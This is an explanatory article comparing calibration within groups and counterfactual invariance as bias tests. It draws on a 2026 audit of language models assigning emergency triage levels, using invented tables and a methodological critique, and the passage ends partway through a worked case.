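# Why calibration within groups and counterfactual invariance can disagree for the same model on the same data

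## What do calibration within groups and counterfactual invariance each measure?

Researchers look for calibration within groups and counterfactual invariance when they check a predictive model for bias. Both properties apply to models that use a description of a person to estimate the chance of an outcome, such as a borrower defaulting, a defendant reoffending or a patient needing a hospital bed. A model is calibrated within groups if its estimates match the actual rate of the outcome in every group. For example, among borrowers given a 70% risk of default, about 70% of the women and 70% of the men should default. A model is counterfactually invariant if its estimate stays the same when someone changes "woman" to "man" in the description and leaves the rest alone.

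Calibration within groups and counterfactual invariance both look like demands for equal treatment, but a model can do much worse on one than on the other because they compare different things. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited five language models that assigned urgency levels to emergency patients. The model with the strongest bias against women when the patient's sex was edited also tied for the smallest difference between the sexes in the calibration test.

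### Scores, outcomes and base rates

Imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which emergency patients it will admit. For each patient, the model returns a score, in this case a probability of admission. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the hospital admitted the patient and 0 if it did not. The group label is the protected attribute stated in the input, here the patient's sex. Suppose the model has scored forty patients and returned only two values, 0.8 and 0.2.

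| Group label | Score | Patients | Admitted | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Female | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Male | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Male | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 20% |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome. The hospital admitted 10 of the 20 women and 7 of the 20 men, so the base rates are 50% for women and 35% for men. Using a different model would not change these rates, as long as the score does not influence who is admitted.

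### Calibration within groups

Write R for the score and A for the group label. A model has calibration within groups if, for every score r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

A model is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who get score r, a share r have the outcome. The model in the table meets this condition. Of the women with a score of 0.8, 80% went on to a ward, and so did 80% of the men with that score. At 0.2, the figure is 20% for both. Half of the women but only a quarter of the men got the higher score, which calibration allows because it doesn't limit how many people in each group get each score.

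Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave a practical reason for wanting calibration within groups. Suppose the hospital had admitted nine of the ten women at 0.8 but only three of the five men. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to read 0.8 as 90% for a woman and 60% for a man. Calibration within groups removes that incentive, because once the doctor has the score, knowing the patient's sex doesn't change the estimated chance of admission.

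For that purpose a weaker condition is enough. It asks only that the outcome rate at each score be equal across groups, whatever the rate is:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r and all groups a and b.

If the hospital's software printed 0.9 wherever the model returned 0.8, women and men with a printed score of 0.9 would still have equal admission rates, but the rate would be 80%. The printed scores would therefore satisfy the weaker condition and violate the stronger one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, call the weaker condition sufficiency and prove that scores satisfying it can be converted into scores that are calibrated within groups. The conversion replaces each score with the outcome rate observed at that score, and one conversion table works for every group because they all have the same rate. No single table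 would work for the hospital that admitted 90% of the women and 60% of the men at the same score.

Most audits test the weaker condition, and for many systems it is the only one that makes sense. The models in the triage audit return a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). A level is not a probability, so we can't check whether it matches the share of patients who went to a ward, but we can check whether women at level 3 went there as often as men at level 3. The scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, are not probabilities either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defined "calibration" as equal reoffending rates across groups at each score, and found that COMPAS roughly met this standard for 6,150 black and white defendants in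 Broward County. "Calibration" can therefore mean either condition in the literature, and a finding that a triage model is "calibrated" usually refers to the weaker one.

Real data never give exactly equal rates, so auditors report a calibration gap, the difference between two groups' outcome rates at the same score or level. Young and Matthews take the largest such difference over the five urgency levels,

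max over k of | P(admitted | level k, female) − P(admitted | level k, male) |,

and count only levels that hold at least 50 women and 50 men, since a rate computed from a handful of patients can be far off by chance. They set 0.03 as the limit of an acceptable gap before they ran the models. In the table above the gap is zero. In the hospital that admitted 90% and 60% at the same score it is 0.3. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the gap alone does not show which sex had the higher admission rate.

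All of these quantities are averages over people who share a score, so *Classification* warns against reading a calibrated score as an individual's probability. Of the ten women at 0.8 in the table, five might have been certain to need a bed while the other five each had a 60% chance. The group's expected admission rate would still be 80%, but the score would be wrong for every woman in it.

### Counterfactual invariance

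Let f be the model, x everything in the input apart from the group label, and a and a′ two possible labels. In the form in which auditors test it, counterfactual invariance is the requirement that

f(x, a) = f(x, a′), for every x.

The test is easy to run on software. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a loan program that reads an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings and employment. The tester runs it on one application, changes only the race, runs it again and checks whether the decision changes. The paper measures discrimination as the share of inputs for which the decision changes. Later audits report essentially the same measure as a flip rate.

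Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the idea to text, where the label is a word in a sentence. One classifier they tested gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being a toxic comment and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Because such scores can differ in the third decimal for no interesting reason, they required only that the two scores lie within some small ε of each other. For language models, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, build both prompts from the same template and content, so that only the demographic expression differs.

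Two such inputs form a counterfactual pair. In the triage audit, each pair describes one patient twice, with the same age, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The sex differs, and the first name changes to match it. Auditors leave out pairs that make no sense or ought to get different answers. Young and Matthews excluded complaints tied to one sex, such as those involving pregnancy or the prostate. Garg and colleagues pointed to "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult. In the remaining pairs, a failure shows that the output depends on the label or its markers, but not whether it should.

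### How Kusner's counterfactual fairness differs

Auditors often trace the swap test to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Their definition asks for something else. It compares the prediction a person receives with the prediction that the same person would have received had they belonged to another group, and in that other world everything that group membership influences may have changed as well. With Ŷ(a) for the prediction when the attribute is a, the condition is

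P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every prediction y.

Both sides of the equation concern a person who actually has features x and attribute a. Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the attribute and unobserved background factors produce the features. One infers the person's background factors from x and a, sets the attribute to a′, and computes the resulting features and prediction. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, restate the definition as a comparison of f(x, a) with f(x′, a′), where x′ stands for the features the person would have had if their attribute were a′. The auditor's swap instead compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′).

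A model can pass either comparison and fail the other. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets prices by car colour. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A price that depends on colour alone is invariant because changing a driver's stated race doesn't change the price. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the same driver might have bought a blue car and paid less if they had been of another race.

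In the opposite case, a model is counterfactually fair, but its score changes when an auditor edits only the attribute. This example is adapted from the supplement to their paper. Let the attribute A be 0 or 1, let U be a background factor that the score ought to reflect, and let the one observed feature be X = A + U. A model that computes X − A recovers U exactly. A person with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 2 and gets a score of 2. Had this person had A = 0, X would have been 2 and the score still 2, so the model is counterfactually fair. But if an auditor changes the recorded value of A to 0 and leaves X at 3, the score becomes 3, because the edited input describes a different person, one with U = 3.

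A prompt swap makes the first kind of comparison, f(x, a) against f(x, a′). It measures the direct effect of the stated label on the score and leaves out any effect that passes through other features. *Fair Enough?* (2023) illustrates this distinction with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women tended to apply to more competitive departments. One can change an applicant's gender and hold the department fixed, or change the gender and let the choice of department change with it. The triage swap holds the other features fixed, so if a patient's sex influenced which medications her doctors prescribed, those medications stay in the edited record.

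The narrower test can be the stricter one. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes an employer whose female staff perform better than the men but whose pay rule favours men by just enough to cancel the difference. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so Kusner's condition holds, but swapping the gender label while keeping her performance record unchanged would show that the rule favours men. The swap also needs no causal model. This is a considerable advantage because the assumptions behind such models are in general impossible to falsify, as Kusner and colleagues concede.

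Papers use the names inconsistently. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020), a paper on removing direct effects from models, uses Kusner's term for the comparison with all else fixed. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of advice from language models, cites Kusner for prompts in which only the identity descriptor varies, as do Young and Matthews for their pairs. Conversely, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define "counterfactual invariance" so that the features may change along with the attribute, and treat it as equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

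### Flip rate and direction

An auditor who has run a model on many counterfactual pairs can report both a flip rate and a directional bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose two members get different scores. Directional bias is a tendency of those flips to go against one group more often than the other. The ten pairs below show why one measure cannot replace the other. Each entry gives the urgency level for the patient described as a woman, then as a man. A higher number means a longer wait.

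| Pair | Model A (woman / man) | Model B (woman / man) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| 4 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| 5 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 6 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| 7 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 9 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| 10 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Both models flip on pairs 1, 4, 6 and 8, so both have a flip rate of 40%. Model A gives the woman the less urgent level in three of its four flips and the man in one. Young and Matthews express this as a ratio of flips against women to flips against men, which for Model A is 3 and for Model B, with two flips each way, is 1. The average level tells the same story: Model A places the women 0.2 levels lower in urgency than the men, and Model B treats the two alike on average. (Four flips would prove nothing about a real model; the audit used more than nine thousand pairs.)

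Model B still fails counterfactual invariance for four patients in ten. Galhotra and colleagues noted that comparing group averages misses this sort of failure because opposite flips cancel. But a high flip rate may have little to do with sex, since a model can change its answers after any rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. General sensitivity to rewording is a less likely explanation when most flips go in the same direction, and Yang and colleagues recommend reporting a regression coefficient, whose sign gives the direction of the shift, alongside the unsigned measures. The flip rate also misses changes in confidence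 that leave the answer the same, such as a drop from 95% to 85%.

### What each test needs

Calibration compares the outcomes of different people who share a score, such as the ten women and five men at 0.8. An auditor can check it from a hospital's past records without running the model again, but has to know what happened to each patient. Invariance compares the scores that one described person gets under two labels. The person can be invented, and the tester doesn't need to know any outcomes, because the check is only whether the two scores match. Neither of the two tables can be used for both checks, since the table of forty patients doesn't include the score each woman would have received as a man and the table of ten pairs doesn't record admission.

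## What happened when one triage model passed the first test and failed the second?

In Young and Matthews's audit, published in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the strongest bias against women. Its calibration gap was well within the audit's limit. But when two descriptions differed only in sex and first name, it rated the woman as less urgent than the man more than twice as often as the reverse. This imbalance is good evidence that the label affected the model's ratings. The flip rate, which is how often the two descriptions received different ratings, is much weaker evidence because the model seems to change its answer about as often when the text is identical.

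### From hospital records to counterfactual pairs

The patients came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. It records each patient's sex, age, race, complaint, vital signs and medications, the urgency level a triage nurse chose, and where the patient went next. The audit excluded children, obstetric cases and people who left before being seen. It then drew 9,368 of the remaining visits, spread across the five urgency levels and eight kinds of complaint. The sample therefore has a higher proportion of very sick patients than a real waiting room, with 16.8% at level 1, the most urgent, compared with 5.9% in the full database.

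On the Emergency Severity Index, level 2 is for high-risk patients and ranks just below resuscitation. Levels 3 to 5 are for stable patients and depend on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, each will probably need. The models had to choose a level from a short text. Its first line gave the patient's name, age and sex, and the lines below gave the complaint, vital signs, history and medications. A nurse has much more to go on and can see, for example, whether a patient is struggling to breathe or unable to walk.

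The database contains no names, so Young and Matthews added first names from lists of 20 for each combination of sex and race. One pair consists of Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, and DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint, blood pressure and pain score of 8. Changing the name along with the sex avoids patients such as a man called Keisha, but either change could then cause a flip. The audit had 9,346 pairs after Young and Matthews excluded 22 patients whose complaints were tied to one sex.

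The five models came from Google, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and OpenAI. All ran at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word and so, in principle, gives the same answer every time. Each model saw every description under four prompts:

- The baseline prompt asked for an urgency level and a brief justification.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason through the complaint, vital signs and likely resource needs first.
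- The "debiased" prompt told the model to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The "blind" prompt used the baseline wording but removed the name, age and sex from the description.

This produced 374,275 usable answers. The authors had set the 0.03 limit for the calibration gap in advance, along with two thresholds for the flip rate. They would attribute a rate below 5% to random variation and treat one above 15% as systematic bias. After seeing results from two models, however, they revised one hypothesis, about which remedies would count as successful, and disclosed the change.

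### Results for the five models

The table gives the results under the baseline prompt, with a 95% confidence interval for each ratio of flips against women to flips against men.

| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 0.013 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.025 |
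| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | 0.026 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 0.020 |

All five models met the calibration limit but exceeded the 5% limit for flips. The two with a clear bias against women had the smallest calibration gaps, and the two with no clear direction of bias had the largest. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor who ranked these by calibration gap would have put the two most biased against women first.

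For the calibration test, the audit counted a patient as admitted if the hospital kept or transferred them, or if they died. DeepSeek's levels corresponded to these admission rates:

| Level assigned by DeepSeek | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 58% | 57% |
| 3 | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 9% | 8% |

Among patients DeepSeek put at level 3, women and men were admitted at almost the same rate. Yet DeepSeek flipped on roughly 1,120 of the 9,346 pairs, and the ratio implies that about 770 of those flips went against the woman and 360 against the man.

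Other common checks would not have revealed the problem either. The shares of women and men that DeepSeek placed at level 1 or 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the audit's limit of 5. DeepSeek also matched the nurses' levels better than any other model except Gemini. Telling it to ignore demographics barely changed its ratio, which was 2.12 under the "debiased" prompt.

The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek flipped against women 91 times and against men 10 times. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would practically never happen. Young and Matthews had predicted before the audit that chest pain would show one of the largest disparities, so they did not single it out from the eight categories after seeing the results. Gemini's ratio was also highest for chest pain, at 4.83. Their other prediction, a large disparity for psychiatric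 complaints, failed. DeepSeek's ratio there was only 1.45, lower than for neurological complaints (3.88) or abdominal pain (2.41).

The authors attribute the disagreement to what each test compares, writing that "Calibration is a within-prediction property; counterfactual invariance is a between-pair property". They call it a "Chouldechova-style dissociation", though they acknowledge that Chouldechova's theorem concerns calibration and error rates, not invariance. They conclude that a regulator who checked only calibration would miss DeepSeek's bias. That conclusion is sound, although a shift affecting a few patients in a hundred would barely change the admission rate at any level, and admission is itself a human decision that may be biased.

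The calibration result also has a weakness, because the paper leaves unclear which descriptions were used. It links "each vignette" to the original patient's record and then compares female vignettes with male ones. These vignettes could be only the original descriptions, or they could include the swapped copies. If the copies are included, every patient with a copy appears once as a woman and once as a man, so the two admission rates will be close almost automatically.

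The reported rates are only slight evidence that the copies are included. Gemini put 1.6% of patients at level 1, which would be around 75 of each sex among the originals. Two groups of that size would typically differ by about five percentage points by chance, but both of Gemini's rates round to 84%. While it remains unclear whether the copies are included, the gap of 0.013 is weaker evidence of ordinary calibration than it looks.

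### The blind prompt as an accidental retest

To tell whether the label caused a flip, one needs to know how often the model gives two different answers to the same text.

The audit appears to contain this information for all five models, though it does not use it this way. The blind prompt removes the whole first line of the description, including the name, age and sex, and changes any remaining "he" or "she" to "they". Everything else was already the same for both members of a pair, so nothing should remain to tell them apart.

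The example texts in the paper's appendix support this reading. Without their first lines, the descriptions of Keisha and DeShawn are identical, including the vital signs, and the appendix prints a single blinded version for both. If the other pairs work the same way, every flip under the blind prompt is a case of a model giving two different answers to the same text.

| Model | Flip rate, baseline | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, baseline | Ratio, blind |
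|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 (0.71 to 2.20) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.13) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.04) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |

Young and Matthews interpret the blind column as a measure of how well blinding works. By that measure, blinding helped Gemini and GPT, did not improve DeepSeek's flip rate and made Nemotron worse. But it is hard to see how hiding a patient's sex could make a model more sensitive to it. A simpler explanation is that Nemotron's answers are very unstable and become more so when the description is shorter.

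The ratios fit this explanation. Random disagreement between two identical texts should favour neither one, so the ratio should be close to 1. The confidence interval includes 1 for all five models, and the ratio lies between 0.93 and 1.00 for the three models with the most blind flips.

Other studies have also found such instability, but its extent varies widely. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same 352 children's cases five times each, with random sampling switched off. Seven models gave identical answers on every run, and two were consistent on about 98% or 99% of cases. MedGemma-4B-PT, a small medical model, gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases, so they dropped it before testing for bias. *ALLMTS* (2026), which evaluates a guideline-based triage system,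 ran four methods ten times on 50 scenarios. The least stable method, a model with web search, changed its answer at least once on 13 of the 50.

The inference could still be wrong. The paper was published without its code, and a fault in the blinding step might have left some difference between the two texts. That difference would need to have had almost no effect on Gemini and to have favoured neither sex in the other models. A provider might also have updated a model between the two runs. The flips would then not be strictly random, but the label still would not have caused them.

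### Why the direction matters more than the flip rate

Subtracting the blind flip rate from the baseline rate does not isolate the effect of the label, because the result can be negative. The difference is 0.1 percentage points for DeepSeek and minus 19.7 for Nemotron. A model's instability depends on the text, and removing the patient's age may leave more cases on the borderline between two levels.

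Even if the instability stayed the same, subtraction could miss a large effect. Suppose a patient is on the borderline between levels 2 and 3, and the model chooses level 3 with probability p when the text says "woman" and q when it says "man". If the two answers are independent, the chances of a flip in each direction are

against the woman: p(1 − q)

against the man: q(1 − p).

If the label has no effect, p and q are equal. If both are 0.5, the two answers differ in half of the pairs, with 25% of all pairs going against the woman and 25% against the man. If the label moves p up to 0.6 and q down to 0.4, flips against the woman rise to 36% and flips against the man fall to 16%. The flip rate rises only from 50% to 52%, but the ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man rises from 1 to 2.25.

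DeepSeek's results look much like this example. Its flip rate was nearly the same with and without the label, but its ratio was 2.15 with the label and 1.00 without it. The example's numbers are invented, and real patients will differ in how close they are to a borderline, but the example shows how a label can change who loses when a model's decisions flip, even if the flip rate barely changes.

The surplus of flips against women is therefore a better guide to the label's effect. For DeepSeek it was about 410 pairs, or 4.4% of the total. If noise is equally likely to cause flips in either direction, it cannot explain a surplus that large. Because the surplus is a net figure, it does not count patients for whom the label worked in the opposite direction, and it cannot show which flips the label caused.

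This also changes how to interpret the other models' flip rates. Gemini's was almost the same as DeepSeek's, but Gemini rarely gave different answers to the same blinded text, so the change of name and sex probably caused most of its flips. They went in both directions, but flips against women exceeded flips against men by about 1.7% of pairs. Instability could explain about half of GPT's flips and all of Mistral's, and there is no clear sign that the label affected Mistral. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate of the five, but its rate is the least informative about the effect of sex. Its small surplus of flips against men may be real, since the confidence interval just excludes 1.

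The 5% threshold also becomes much less meaningful. It was chosen to separate bias from random variation, but three of the five models exceeded it on text that apparently had not changed.

### The Gemini retest and the change of provider

Young and Matthews ran one deliberate retest. They sent the same 500 descriptions to Gemini twice and got 499 usable pairs of answers. Two pairs (0.4%) differed, both between levels 3 and 4. They took this as confirmation that the effects they had observed came from changes to the input. That is reasonable for Gemini, whose blind flip rate of 0.5% is close to the retest result. The retest did not cover the other four models, and Young and Matthews list retesting those as a priority for future work.

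The main audit ran Gemini through Ollama Cloud, while the retest ran it through OpenRouter. Providers like these run models on their own servers, and two providers may set up the same model differently. The paper describes the change of provider as a limitation. If the blinded pairs are identical, though, the main audit already contains a retest of Gemini on Ollama Cloud, with 9,346 pairs instead of 499.

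The change of provider matters more for Gemini's ablations, the follow-up experiments meant to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the sex. These experiments changed only the sex, changed only the name to another from the same sex and race, or removed both name and sex but kept the age.

| What changed | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
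| Name and sex | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Sex only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same sex | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and sex removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

Oddly, changing only the sex or only the name flipped more of Gemini's answers than changing both. The paper suggests that a matching name and sex reinforce each other and make the model's answers more stable, and that the bias against women appears only when the two are combined.

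A simpler explanation may be that the provider changed. The test compared the model's answer to each edited description with its answer to the original. Gemini's ablations ran on OpenRouter and produced 28,038 usable answers, exactly three for each of the 9,346 pairs. That leaves no answers from rerunning the originals, so the original answers must have come from the earlier runs on Ollama Cloud. Every comparison in the three lower rows would then involve a change of provider as well as a change to the text.

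If the two providers' versions of Gemini disagree on about 18% of patients, all three experiments would show a flip rate near 18% whatever they changed in the text, and all three did. Such disagreements would also add flips in both directions and pull the ratio towards 1. The experiment therefore can't show whether Gemini reacted to the name, the sex or both together. Running the original descriptions through OpenRouter would show whether the flips came from the changes to the text or from the change of provider.

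### What DeepSeek's ablations show

DeepSeek's ablations are easier to interpret because they used the same provider as its main runs. Its flip rate stayed between 9.9% and 12.9% whichever part of the text changed, close to the 11.9% it showed when apparently nothing changed. The ratio varied much more, from 1.02 when a name was replaced with another of the same sex, to 1.57 when only the stated sex changed, to 2.15 when the name changed as well. Changing the stated sex alone was enough to produce a bias against women, and a matching name seems to have strengthened it.

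The last row is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 when the audit removed name and sex but kept age, and 1.00 under the full blind prompt, which also removes age. Young and Matthews conclude that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounts for the remaining bias.

The ratios of 1.25 and 1.00 come from different comparisons. The 1.00 for the full blind prompt comes from comparing two blinded descriptions with each other. If those are the same text, the ratio will be close to 1 no matter what information remains in them. The 1.25 comes from comparing the version that keeps age with the original description, which still states the patient's name and sex. We would expect a ratio above 1 there if DeepSeek treats a patient labelled as a woman differently from a patient with no label. The drop from 1.25 to 1.00 is therefore no evidence that age carries any bias.

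### Comparing a demographic edit with a paraphrase

A retest measures how often a model gives different answers to the same text. A model could give the same answer every time and still change it after any small edit, and Gemini could be such a model. Its blind flip rate shows that it rarely changes its answer when the text stays the same, but not that it would have kept its answer if someone had replaced "pain" with "ache".

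Yang and colleagues, who found nearly equal flip rates for gender swaps and paraphrases, argue that every demographic edit changes both what the text says about the patient and how it is worded. To estimate how much the wording matters, they compare each demographic edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The size has to match because larger edits cause more flips. For one question about whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

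They used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models are sensitive to gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient. The team altered the descriptions in four ways: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They measured the change in five ways, which gave 120 statistical tests. Only 5 tests, none involving gender, showed an effect clearly larger than that of a matched paraphrase. All 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model.

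The team also asked each question ten times without changing the text, to see how much the answers varied at random. The edit's effect exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of those 14 effects, including both that involved a gender swap, did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, so they would have seemed to matter if the retest had been the only comparison. The two comparisons use somewhat different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

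These results don't rule out an effect of gender. One hundred patients are too few to detect a small effect, and paraphrasing a medical description can accidentally change its meaning, which raises the baseline that gender swaps are compared with. On the medical exam questions, the larger of two models changed its answer after 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, a small but statistically significant difference.

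The method can detect a bias that has a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen models thousands of short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. With the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40%. Most of these shifts were too small to change the answer.

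The triage audit has no paraphrase baseline, but DeepSeek's name-only experiment comes close to one. It replaced Keisha with Aaliyah and left the patient's sex and race unchanged. The flip rate was 9.9%, only about two percentage points below the rate for changing name and sex together, but the ratio was 1.02, compared with 2.15 when both changed. A harmless edit would therefore produce roughly the same flip rate, but not DeepSeek's bias against women. Gemini has no comparable control, because its name-only experiment also changed the provider.

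### Can the wording of a test create a false direction?

Random noise and general sensitivity to edits should affect both sexes about equally, so neither is likely to produce a ratio of 2.15, but an unnatural test sentence might. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) studied tests that insert a group label into a fixed sentence, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". They asked models to judge whether such sentences were positive, neutral or negative. Across many models and three sets of sentences, the models tended to judge sentences about white people more negatively than those about most other groups.

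The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility towards white people. They hypothesize that American writers usually mention race only when a person is not white, so a model trained on such text treats "a White cartoonist" as unusual. Linguists use the term markedness for this habit of leaving the default group unnamed. Kohankhaki and colleagues report similar irregularities for gender and sexuality, but they have not shown that markedness is the cause. They say that showing this would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently.

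The problem is probably smaller in triage. Medical notes routinely give every patient's sex, so "59-year-old male" is as ordinary as "59-year-old female". The distortion would also probably run the other way, because in the sentence tests it counted against the default group, which for sex would be men, whereas DeepSeek's bias was against women. No one has tested this on the triage descriptions. Researchers could do so by wording the same information in several natural ways, such as "Ms" and "Mr" or only "she" and "he", and checking whether the ratio stays above 1.

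### Evidence from newer models

Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released newer models than those in the audit, and no one appears to have repeated the full audit on them with both tests. Several studies address some of the same questions.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) is the closest example. It gave three newer models the same description of a patient with a constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the stated age and sex. It ran each version 30 times, so variation between runs shows up as a percentage and can't be mistaken for an effect of the stated age or sex. The table shows how often each model sent a 25-year-old to the emergency room.

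| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |

At age 65 the difference disappeared in all three models. Wong attributes the gap to diagnosis. The models tended to put a young woman's symptoms down to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and to send her to an ordinary appointment. For young men they more often suggested a possible tumour. The paper argues that the symptoms call for urgent examination in either case.

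This is strong evidence that newer models can still respond to a patient's sex, but it covers a single set of symptoms. It also differs from the earlier audit, in which the older Gemini's bias against women was greatest among patients over 65, with a ratio of 2.13, and absent among those under 45. The size and even the existence of a bias may therefore depend heavily on which complaints an audit includes. Because the patient was invented, there is also no outcome to check calibration against.

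The ten-model study by Aljohani and colleagues, by contrast, checked stability carefully and used real children's records. It varied race, language, insurance and living conditions but did not vary sex. Adding the line "Language: English" to a description changed the triage level that one small Qwen model assigned in 19% of cases, and stating that the patient needed an interpreter changed it in 26%. Much of the 26% may come from a general sensitivity to any added line, but the interpreter line mostly made the model rate the child as more urgent, while the English line mostly made it rate the child as less urgent.

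In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, on simulated patients whose true risk the researchers knew. They never stated the patient's group, but they changed fields that tend to differ between groups. In one experiment, those fields had no bearing on risk, and the models could have learned this from 80 worked examples. Changing the fields still moved the models' choice of whom to treat first by 21 to 29 percentage points.

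An earlier study, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), applied the method to human triage. It trained a language model to imitate the decisions in a large set of French emergency records and then swapped the patients' sex. It found a consistent difference between the sexes, and found it again in the American MIMIC-IV records. According to the paper, the result describes patterns in documentation, and conclusions about bedside care would first need checks such as a blinded reassessment by clinicians or a comparison with patients' outcomes.

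## Can a model have either property without the other?

A model can be calibrated within groups without being counterfactually invariant, and vice versa. Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so the four cases below use small invented populations to show why. In each case, a hospital again predicts which emergency patients it will admit, using a model that sees only each patient's symptoms and sex. Half of the patients are women, and each kind of symptom is equally common among women and men, except where a variation changes this. "True risk" means the share of patients with given symptoms and sex whom the hospital admits.

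### Case 1: sex predicts the outcome and the model uses it

Half of the patients have mild symptoms and half have severe ones. At each severity, the hospital admits men somewhat more often than women. One model outputs the true admission risk for each combination of sex and severity. Another does not use sex and outputs the average admission risk for each severity.

| Patient | True risk | Score from the model that uses sex | Score from the model that ignores sex |
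|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, mild symptoms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Man, mild symptoms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Woman, severe symptoms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Man, severe symptoms | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The model that uses sex is calibrated within groups. Everyone with a score of 0.1 is a woman with mild symptoms, and the hospital admits 10% of those women. The other three scores also match the admission rates of the patients who receive them. But the model is not invariant, because changing "woman" to "man" raises the score by 0.1 whatever the symptoms. The flip rate is therefore 100%.

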